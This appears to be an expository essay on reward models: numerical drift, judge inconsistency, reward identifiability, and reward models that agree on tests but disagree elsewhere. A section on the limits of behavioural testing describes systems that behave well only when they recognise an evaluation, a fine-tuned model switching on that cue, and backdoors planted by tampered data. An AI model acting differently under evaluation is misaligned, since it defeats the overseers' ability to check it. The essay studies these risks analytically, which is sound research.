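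*Factorized Context Attention* reports larger shifts in the scores Qwen3-4B gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Increasing the batch size from one to eight moved the scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, which changed five or six of 225 answers, depending on the method of answering. If reward scores shifted that much, two typical shifts in opposite directions would erase the toy model's margin of 0.5 between A and B. But bf16 stores numbers as large as those option scores in steps of 0.125, and numbers between 2 and 4 in steps of about 0.016, so a reward model's scores may well shift less if they are small.

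The closest analogue to a scoring head is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state as input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, as a linear head does. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters, to detect spam or to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. He then changed the batch size, the precision or both, and compared each probe's classifications of the same texts. When the input was the hidden state at the end of a fixed text, as it is in a reward model, 0.076% of classifications changed, or about one in 1,300. When he used fp32 throughout and varied only the batch size, none of 201,960 classifications changed.

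These results suggest that rounding reverses very few of a scalar reward model's preferences. The rate for reward models is probably higher than the one Khatri measured, because most messages are clearly spam or clearly not, while a reward model often has to compare two good answers. His batches of 4 to 16 were also small for a commercial server. He found that accuracy is a poor measure of the problem, because newly wrong verdicts offset newly right ones. When probes read the twentieth token of text the model was generating, accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points while 2.76% of individual verdicts changed.

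### Why generative judges are worse placed

A generative judge writes its assessment one token at a time, and each token becomes input for those that follow, so a rounding difference that changes one word also changes the input for every later token. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the runs had different tokens. At that point, the probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text had diverged and in 0.15% where it had not.

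The longer a model's answer, the more chances it has to diverge between runs. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, and always chose the most probable token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, more than 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged somewhere across the set-ups in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. For a model of similar size that doesn't write out long reasoning, the bf16 figure was 1.7 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports a similar contrast between tasks. Between repeated runs, at most 1.5% of results flipped on short classification tasks, and up to 9.8% on arithmetic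 word problems, which need longer answers.

Sampling adds variation on purpose. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero it takes the most probable token, and at one it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A judge that samples may reach different verdicts on identical text even when the arithmetic is repeatable.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. At a temperature of one, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. In the worst case 56% did, which can exceed half because a judge could also declare a tie. At a temperature of zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

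These figures probably overstate how inconsistent an ordinary judge is. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the flips reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Swapping the answers changes the model's input, so a different verdict after a swap is consistent with thesis 1.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with the same prompt and settings. When the models compared chatbot conversations, the most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small models repeated their scores exactly over three runs in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases. The studies used different models, tasks and forms of verdict, and their results are too far apart for any single figure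 to describe generative judges as a class.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, attributed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs to temperature, depending on the judge. One judge became fully repeatable at temperature zero. But making a judge repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off, Qwen3-32B was 79.2% accurate at detecting summaries that contradicted their source, compared with 79.4% for an average sampled run and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs. Voting is slow, however. Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 trials to match the verdict of 50 trials 95% of the time.

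Rounding also affects the scores that developers read from the probability of a judge's verdict token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues found in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably with the other prompts in the batch, while those close to 0 or 1 barely change, so these scores are least stable when neither verdict is strongly favoured.

### What else has to be fixed

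For thesis 1 to hold of a real system, the weights and the text of the prompt and response are not enough. The base also has to include:

- The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If a new version splits a word differently, the network receives different numbers for the same text.
- The prompt template, meaning the instructions and markers that surround the prompt and response. When Yagubyan replaced his judges' instructions with an equivalent set in other words, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.
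- The precision of the weights and of the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that production systems score responses during training with 8-bit versions of reward models, which can differ from the full-precision versions that developers evaluate.
- The kernels, along with the hardware and software that select them. Unless the kernels are batch-invariant, this item includes the rest of the batch. The researchers behind *ScaleRLT* (2026) could replay a model's outputs bit for bit, but they had to match the batch composition, the schedule of steps and the kernels, and to fix the versions of 137 software packages.
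- The temperature and the random seed, for a judge that samples. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random draws.

A defender of thesis 1 can count everything on the list as input or arithmetic, and the experiments support her. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their runs without changing the batch, nothing flipped. Something could have flipped, so the enlarged thesis has some content. It implies that whenever two scores differ, something on the list differs too.

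But most of the list lies outside the model. Rounding shows up first in the activations, which are part of the model's internal state, so the weights and activations together still fix the score. The weights and the text don't fix the activations, though, because these can also depend on how many other people are using the server, which isn't part of the reward model.

Adding the seed to the base saves the thesis but is a bigger concession, because the weights and the text fix only how probable each verdict is, and the seed determines which one is given. Two runs that give different verdicts because of the seed are consistent with thesis 1. They violate thesis 2, which requires equal responses to get equal scores, because the seed has nothing to do with the merits of either response. Drift from rounding violates thesis 2 in the same way, though usually by much less.

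If a reward model returns a single number, the weights and the text fix its score on a given system to within some amount d, even if the batch varies. They therefore also fix every preference whose margin is more than 2d. An engineer can estimate d by scoring the same responses in batches of different sizes, at several response lengths. If she needs exact scores, she can use slower, batch-invariant kernels so that other users' requests no longer affect the score.

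## What a finite set of tests cannot settle

An engineer can test only a tiny share of the texts a reward model might read, even if she removes every source of numerical drift so that the model always gives the same text the same score. How useful those tests are depends on what she wants to infer from them.

Training and testing a reward model involve two inferences that are easy to confuse. During training, developers use labellers' choices to infer a hidden reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the labellers want it. During testing, an auditor uses the scores a finished model gave to some texts to infer the scores it would give to others. Nobody can observe the labellers' reward function directly, whereas the auditor can check any individual score by running the model, though she can't check them all.

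### Why comparisons don't link different prompts

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define a second reward function r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the margin between two responses, and for two responses to the same prompt the margin under r′ is

r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

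Both functions therefore give every comparison the same probability, so they have the same training loss on any set of comparisons, however large. The constant b was a single number for the whole model, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the shift here can depend on the prompt. This leaves one number undetermined for each prompt.

Suppose responses A and B answer a medical question and score 2.0 and 1.5, while two answers to a request for a recipe score 4.0 and 3.0. Adding c = −3 to the recipe scores and c = 0 to the medical scores changes the recipe scores to 1.0 and 0.0. Both versions fit the labels equally well, but the recipes score above both medical answers in the first version and below both in the second. A developer who mixes prompts and deletes every answer that scores below 1.8 is relying on how scores compare across prompts, which the comparisons don't determine.

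The trained network still gives definite scores to all four answers. Its c(x) depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the course of its training. Some developers then adjust c(x) by convention. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work that shifted the scores to average zero on every prompt. This shift gives the average answer to a hard question the same score as the average answer to an easy one, even if they differ in quality.

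The choice of c(x) doesn't matter for training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by c(x) lead to the same optimal policy. In the earlier formula, adding c(x) multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, e^(β·c(x)), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to a single prompt, so c(x) can't affect them either.

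Labellers could link scores across prompts by comparing responses to different prompts. If someone compares a recipe with a medical answer, the two prompts' constants no longer cancel, so the margin includes the difference between them. Enough such comparisons would leave only one constant undetermined for the whole model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory limits comparisons to one prompt. It also shows that, if scores follow a bell curve within each prompt, they differ more on average between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. But a labeller would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre medical answer, and it isn't obvious that people have a single scale for that.

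### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

A reward function is partially identifiable when the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity several kinds of data leave, even in unlimited supply. They consider an agent that acts over many steps. At each step it starts in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is less than 1.

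Demonstrations of perfectly optimal behaviour narrow down the reward function the least. Any reward function that makes the same actions best in the states the agent visits will fit them, and rewards in states it never visits can vary almost freely. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, provided that worse mistakes are rarer in a known way. Its choices in every state then determine the reward function up to two kinds of change.

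One is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ can be almost any function of the state. Over a whole run, these added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. For a chatbot, the starting state is the prompt, so this term acts as c(x).

The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a kitchen or a hallway. Rewards of 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or −10 and 12 for the two rooms all average 1, so an agent that maximises its average reward will act the same way under each.

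Comparisons can narrow down the reward more than demonstrations can. If labellers compare fragments of behaviour of any length using the Bradley-Terry rule, their choices determine the reward of everything that can happen. If they compare only complete runs, potential shaping remains possible, but Φ must have the same value at every starting state. That leaves one constant instead of one per prompt, because Skalse and colleagues let labellers compare runs that start in different states.

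Labellers who sometimes make mistakes are more informative than labellers who never do. If they choose A over B 62 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry rule implies that A's score is about 0.5 higher. If they always choose A because it is better, their choices show only that A's score is higher. Knowing the order of the scores may not be enough to choose an action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The second is better because its average reward is 1.5. Changing the 3 to 1.5 keeps the three rewards in the same order but lowers that average to 0.75, which makes the first action better.

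Skalse and colleagues treat leftover ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. Most kinds of data they studied meet this condition when the purpose is to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, but error-free comparisons are the notable exception.

Moving to a new environment is riskier. If the action above always leads to the kitchen there, its reward is 1, 0 or −10, depending on which of the three functions was learned. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different effects in the new environment, this kind of ambiguity means its average reward there could be any value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where the agent lands. Comparing fragments avoids this ambiguity because it fixes the reward for each possible result separately, but it doesn't fix the reward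 for results that were impossible in the old environment.

These results assume unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the theory describes, but reward models learn from limited labels, often one per pair, given by people who don't follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later study of learning rewards from behaviour, concludes that eliminating both problems will never be realistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

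### Separating what people want from how they choose

Suppose labellers keep choosing a response that is polite but mostly wrong. Their choices fit three explanations. They may care more about politeness than accuracy, they may care about accuracy but mistake a courteous tone for it, or they may want inaccurate answers and be good at finding them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem applies to every reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Even if she knows π perfectly, she can't rule out any R, because for every R there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. Watching the person in more situations can remove some of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, but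 it doesn't necessarily help here.

The usual response to having too many explanations is to pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that several absurd ones are about as short as any:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply carries out π.
- The person wants only to do whatever π does, and the planner maximises that.
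- The person wants to avoid whatever π does, and the planner does the opposite of what the person wants.

Each adds only a few lines of code to a program for π, and any explanation of the behaviour has to produce π. Worse, one can reverse both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation with almost no extra code. The behaviour stays the same, so one can't distinguish what someone values from its exact opposite by searching for the shortest program.

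They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing, because the accepted explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where a "law" that merely lists every event in history also fits the evidence, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

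The upside-down explanation is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Two physical theories that predict the same events in every situation are equally useful for prediction. But a developer who wants an AI system to maximise R needs the right R, and reversing its sign would be disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing information has to come from normative assumptions about what people want or how rationally they pursue it, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

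Reward modelling makes such an assumption when it uses the Bradley-Terry rule, which treats labellers' errors as noise that is most common when two responses are nearly equal. If labellers make the same error every time, the model learns it as a preference, as happened with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### From tested texts to untested ones

An auditor of a scalar reward model doesn't face the planner problem, because the model outputs its score directly. Her difficulty is that she has a limited number of scores:

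1. She has recorded the model's scores on a finite set of texts.
2. The model could receive other texts.
3. Among the functions the model might compute, some match her record exactly and give different scores to texts outside it.
4. The record is all she has to go on.

It follows that she can't tell which of these functions the model computes.

The first two premises are safe to accept. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of only ten tokens, so nobody will test them all. A rival to the toy model illustrates the third premise. It computes 2a + p but adds 5 whenever a text mentions the year 2090, so it matches the original on every test that doesn't mention 2090. If only response B mentions that year, the rival scores it 6.5 instead of 1.5 and ranks it above the much more accurate A. If both responses mention it, both gain 5 and their ranking doesn't change.

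Whether the third premise holds depends on what the network can compute. Two scores were enough to identify the toy model's weights earlier because the engineer already knew that the score had the form w₁a + w₂p. The rival doesn't have that form, so she had ruled it out before testing anything. She can't rule it out this way for a network with billions of weights, because a single unit that detects "2090" and feeds into the scoring head would be enough to implement it.

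The auditor can detect this rival by testing texts that mention 2090, but another could add 5 for 2091, or for 2090 only when the text is in French. Each rival scores some text differently, so she is better placed than someone choosing between Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, which all predict the same behaviour everywhere.

Even a rare exception can matter, because training a policy can make it common. Suppose a policy mentions 2090 in one answer out of 1,000, and these answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Training against the rival raises that share to about 13% with β = 1 and to nearly 100% with β = 10.

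### When a system can recognise a test

More testing may not help if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two hypotheses about a system normatively indistinguishable if they predict exactly the same results under a given evaluation. One might be that the system always follows its rules, and the other that it follows them only during tests. His theorem has three assumptions:

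- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible systems include some that respond to signs of being evaluated.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically throughout the evaluation but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test within that evaluation can distinguish the two systems, because if both give every response with the same probability in every situation the evaluator sees, they produce the same data with the same probability. This proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption. The second is a reason to expect that such pairs exist, and is also why collecting more data with the same kind of test might not separate them.

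Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated robot crossing a field of lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. One version of the robot always avoids the lava, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 evaluation runs, both failed less than 0.01% of the time. In deployment, the careful robot failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%.

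He also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and a "comply" label when they mentioned deployment. It gave the right label every time on new prompts when the instructions were worded as in training. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds. The experiment shows that a real network can contain a switch of this kind, though this one depended heavily on the exact wording.

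The first assumption clearly applies to reward models, and the second applies in a weaker form. A scalar reward model can detect an evaluation only through the text it reads, but benchmark questions often have a recognisable format that a large network can respond to. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes fragility, where a system relies on features that happen to be common in tests, from strategic dependence, where it pursues different objectives in different settings, but his theorem covers both.

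Fragility is the more plausible risk for a scalar reward model. It is trained to match labels on separate pairs of responses, which creates no incentive to score tests differently from other inputs. There seems to be no published evidence of a reward model treating evaluations strategically. A generative judge is closer to the systems Santos-Grueiro has in mind. The third assumption holds for any network flexible enough to compute both the original toy model and its 2090 rival, but that doesn't make the rival likely.

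More encouragingly, he also proves that the less a system's input reveals about whether it is being evaluated, the less its average behaviour can differ between evaluation and use. An auditor can use this by testing a reward model on responses from real training runs instead of a benchmark. She would need to keep testing, because the policy's responses change as it learns.

### Whether simplicity makes the rivals improbable

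The best reply to the finite-test argument rejects its fourth premise. Besides her record of scores, the auditor knows that the model was produced by training, which tends to produce simple functions. A function with a special clause for 2090 is possible, but there is no reason to expect training to add one. Scientists reason the same way when they assume that gravity won't reverse next week.

The original function and its rival predict the same result for every test without 2090, so by Bayes' rule those tests leave their relative probability unchanged. If the rival was a billion times less probable than the original before testing, it still is afterwards. The auditor's confidence in the original over its rival therefore comes entirely from what she believed about training before she began testing.

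She also has to consider all the rivals together. Suppose each yes-or-no choice needed to describe a clause halves its probability. A clause that takes 30 choices makes a rival about a billion times less probable than the original, but there are about a billion such clauses, so together the rivals could be as probable as the original. Testing helps because each test eliminates the rivals that would have changed its result. The remaining rivals mostly have rare triggers, and random tests can put a statistical limit on how often those triggers would change a result, as long as the texts in use are like the tested ones.

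The reply works only if "simple" has a definite meaning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that the difference in length between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language in which the 2090 rival is shorter than the original. For a reward model, the relevant kind of simplicity is how easily its network learns a function. This probably depends partly on the language model it started from, as its scores do, so a function that is simple for a model built on Llama may not be simple for one built on Gemma.

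Training also has to favour simple functions strongly enough, and whether it does is an empirical question about real networks. Developers can partly test this by training the same model several times and comparing the copies on new texts. Skalse and colleagues argue that in environments very different from the one that supplied the data, a learned reward function depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

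Even then, the simplest function may not be the one the developers want. Suppose every accurate response in the training data and the tests is also confident in tone. "Reward confidence" may be easier to learn than "reward accuracy", and a preference for simplicity would then select the wrong rule. So the appeal to simplicity is much better at ruling out arbitrary exceptions than shortcuts like this one.

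Finally, the appeal to simplicity requires that nothing in the training data encouraged the exception. Santos-Grueiro says his fine-tuned model answers this appeal, since ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to install the switch. But those examples rewarded the switch directly. They show that a network with a bias towards simplicity can still learn an exception it is taught, not that it would develop one without being taught. A reward model might learn the 2090 bonus because labellers happened to like a batch of stories set in that year, or because someone tampered with the data. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

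## Reward models that agree on tests and disagree elsewhere

The rival functions in the last section were hypothetical, but real ones are easy to produce. A developer can train several reward models on the same preference data, check that they do equally well on a test, and compare their scores on other texts. Researchers who tried this found that the models often disagree on those texts.

Two equally accurate reward models can still disagree often. If each ranks 71% of test pairs correctly, they may get the same pairs wrong and agree on everything, or get entirely different pairs wrong and agree on only 42%. Even models that agree on every test pair can differ elsewhere. Suppose every polite answer in the training and test data is also long, so that a length feature l always equals p. Then r = 2a + p and r = 2a + l give identical scores on all of that data, but they choose differently between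 a short polite answer and a long curt one of equal accuracy. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when the models it produces do reliably well on familiar data but vary on unfamiliar data.

### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

The clearest early evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?*, a Google paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model learned from. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for several tasks, including summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

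The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Each model then picked the best of 16 new responses to a prompt. Two reward models built on different language models picked the same response only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on the size and task. Two that shared a language model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

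These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because 16 responses often include several good ones, and two models can pick different ones while scoring both highly. Among the largest summarisation models, an average response scored 0.67, and a model gave its own pick 2.45. Reward models built on other language models gave that pick 2.02, which is about three quarters of the improvement over the average response. For reward models built on the same language model, the figure was about nine tenths. Using larger models did not remove the gap. The researchers could compare scores across models because they had added a small penalty during training that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which fixes the otherwise arbitrary c(x).

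Training a policy increased the disagreement between reward models. The researchers sampled the policy's summaries at regular intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training continued, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original policy was weak. A policy that drifts further writes text less like the responses that people labelled, so the labels constrain the reward models' scores for that text less.

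McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, saw the same thing in a simulation small enough to inspect. An agent was supposed to stay in one of two rooms. The agent trained alongside the reward network mostly did so, so the comparisons contained little about the other room, where the network sometimes gave high rewards for no reason. When the researchers froze the network and trained new agents on it from scratch, some did much better than the first agent, but almost as many earned close to zero true reward. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures in this environment.

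Averaging reward models helps with language models too, though less. Eisenstein and colleagues used one of their largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a bigger reward model scored the pick above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when they picked with the average of five reward models built on the same language model, and to 90% when the five were built on different language models.

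Some errors remained after averaging because all five models made them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data, yet a policy trained against the average came to write lists about half the time. So a developer who trains several copies and finds that they agree can't conclude that the labels caused the agreement, because the copies may share a tendency that came from somewhere else.

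### Ten scoring heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, looked for disagreement between reward models while holding almost everything else constant. They trained one reward model, based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, on about 50,000 preference pairs and stopped early. Then they added nine more scoring heads, froze the layers beneath, and continued training all ten heads on the same data. Every head took the same hidden state of 2,048 numbers as input.

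The ten scores for a response had a variance between 3 and 14, with a median above 3 on each of four test sets. A variance of 3 means a standard deviation of about 1.7, more than three times the toy model's margin between A and B. The researchers also found that the margins varied substantially across heads, so the heads differed by more than constants, which would have left the margins the same.

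The variances don't rule out a difference in scale. If one head computes 2a + p and another computes 4a + 2p, the second head's margins are twice as large, but both heads always give the same response the highest score. The variances therefore don't show how often the heads would rank two responses in opposite orders, so they are weaker evidence than the best-of-16 choices.

The heads also trained only briefly. Banerjee and colleagues ran about 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which could move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most, about the size of the random values that such heads usually start with. Much of the spread is probably left over from those starting values. Fitting a linear head to a frozen network is logistic regression, which has no separate local minima where different heads could get stuck, so with this much data, longer training should have made them converge. Developers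 often stop training early, so a finished reward model may contain some of this randomness, but the experiment provides little evidence about what the preference data could have determined.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Nobody can score every possible response, but a model's vocabulary is small enough to score every single-token response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They began with the earlier question about the greatest thing ever and scored every token as a response, which gave a complete ranking with no sampling error. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of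 computer code.

All ten rankings were positively correlated but differed greatly. The two models from one developer that put "Love" and "Freedom" at the top also differed at the bottom. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave many of its lowest to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, although the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

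Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard did tend to rank tokens similarly, and leaderboard position predicted similarity better than developer, size or base model did. These influences are hard to separate with only ten models, because the top three were all built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma and all six Llama models placed below them. The base model still had a small effect after the researchers accounted for leaderboard position.

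They also compared the models with people, using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Visitors had made 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 items, from "Sliced bread" to "Gravity". They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between two reward models, τ averaged 0.55, so they would put about 78 in every 100 pairs of items in the same order. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, it averaged 0.29, or about 65 pairs in 100. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors are not a representative sample of humanity, so differences between them and the models are harder to interpret than differences among the models.

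The scores were also lopsided, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the rest. When the researchers matched the tokens to a dictionary that rates words from −5 for very negative to 5 for very positive, scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, so these models separated good answers from very good ones more sharply than bad from very bad. This may suit finding the best response, but it is less suitable for steering a policy away from the worst ones. The models also agreed less with the website's visitors on the things the visitors ranked lowest than on those they ranked highest.

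Which words the models distinguished most sharply depended on the question. With "best" in place of "greatest", nine of the ten models again separated positive words more sharply than negative ones. With "worst", negative words scored higher, and on average the models separated those more sharply, though only five of the ten did so individually. Christian and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people chose between a holiday with many attractions and drawbacks and one with few of either. People tended to choose the first both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel.

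The ranking for "worst" was not the reverse of the ranking for "best". Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and some, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a fragment of code is a poor answer to either question and "depends" is a defensible answer to both. Under Thesis 2, the score can change with the question, because a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other. But the result counts against the idea that a reward model stores a single scale of how good things are and reverses it when asked for the worst.

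Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each word's emotional rating held constant. The effect then remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst", so the evidence for a general bonus is mixed. The researchers suggest that the bonus, where it exists, comes from the underlying language model, which was originally trained to predict the next word.

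### What the language model contributes

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues followed up that suggestion by expanding the three earlier prompts to 54, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and sorting words using two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed.

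Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they prefer freedom over love.

The second dictionary covers moral concerns. For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the negative prompts, the difference reversed for care, as it should if the models value care differently, but kept the same direction for authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model that ranks loyalty words higher for both kinds of prompt may score those words highly whatever the prompt is.

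To find out why the reward models differed on agency and communion, the researchers measured the probability that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 nouns as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, both before and after instruction tuning. The difference was therefore present before anyone trained a reward model.

They also compared the two language models by reversing the formula for how a reward changes a policy's probabilities. This gives the reward that would turn one language model, π₁, into another, π₂:

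r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

The raw ratio exaggerates the importance of tokens that neither model would write. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, compared with 1.4 for a word that goes from 10% to 40%. The researchers therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.35 for the common word and almost nothing for the rare token. On this measure, the word that most distinguished Llama from Gemma was "Freedom", and "Love" came last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

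This shows that the language models and the reward models share a pattern, but not how it passes from one to the other. The researchers' training experiments come closer to isolating the cause. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data, saving copies every 1,000 steps. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

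They repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and they estimate that closing it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. However, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group used a training method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases as well.

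Some difference between two trained models is expected, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing the random seed is enough to produce one. But differences caused by seeds would have no consistent direction, and the ten public models differed by family in the same direction as the matched pairs.

### What follows about the preference data

A difference in weights doesn't matter if it leaves the scores unchanged, as when two hidden units swap places. The models here, however, give different scores and pick different responses. Although a model's weights determine its scores, the preference data don't determine the weights, or even the function they compute.

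In theory, unlimited comparisons covering every possible response would fix the difference in score between any two responses to the same prompt, and the experiments with Llama and Gemma show some movement in that direction with more data. But real datasets cover a small part of what a policy might write, and training moves the policy towards the part they don't cover. Outside the labelled region, a reward model's scores depend on the network's initial weights and on chance details of its training.

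The outcome is fixed again if the base also includes the starting weights, the seeds, the order of the examples and the rest of the training procedure. Anyone who repeated all of that with the same arithmetic would get the same reward model. The preference data are then only one of the things that determine the reward model, although they are what people have in mind when they say that it represents human preferences. Another is the language model it starts from, which developers may have chosen for its price or its benchmark results. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is also a choice of values.

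### Whether one-word answers are a fair test

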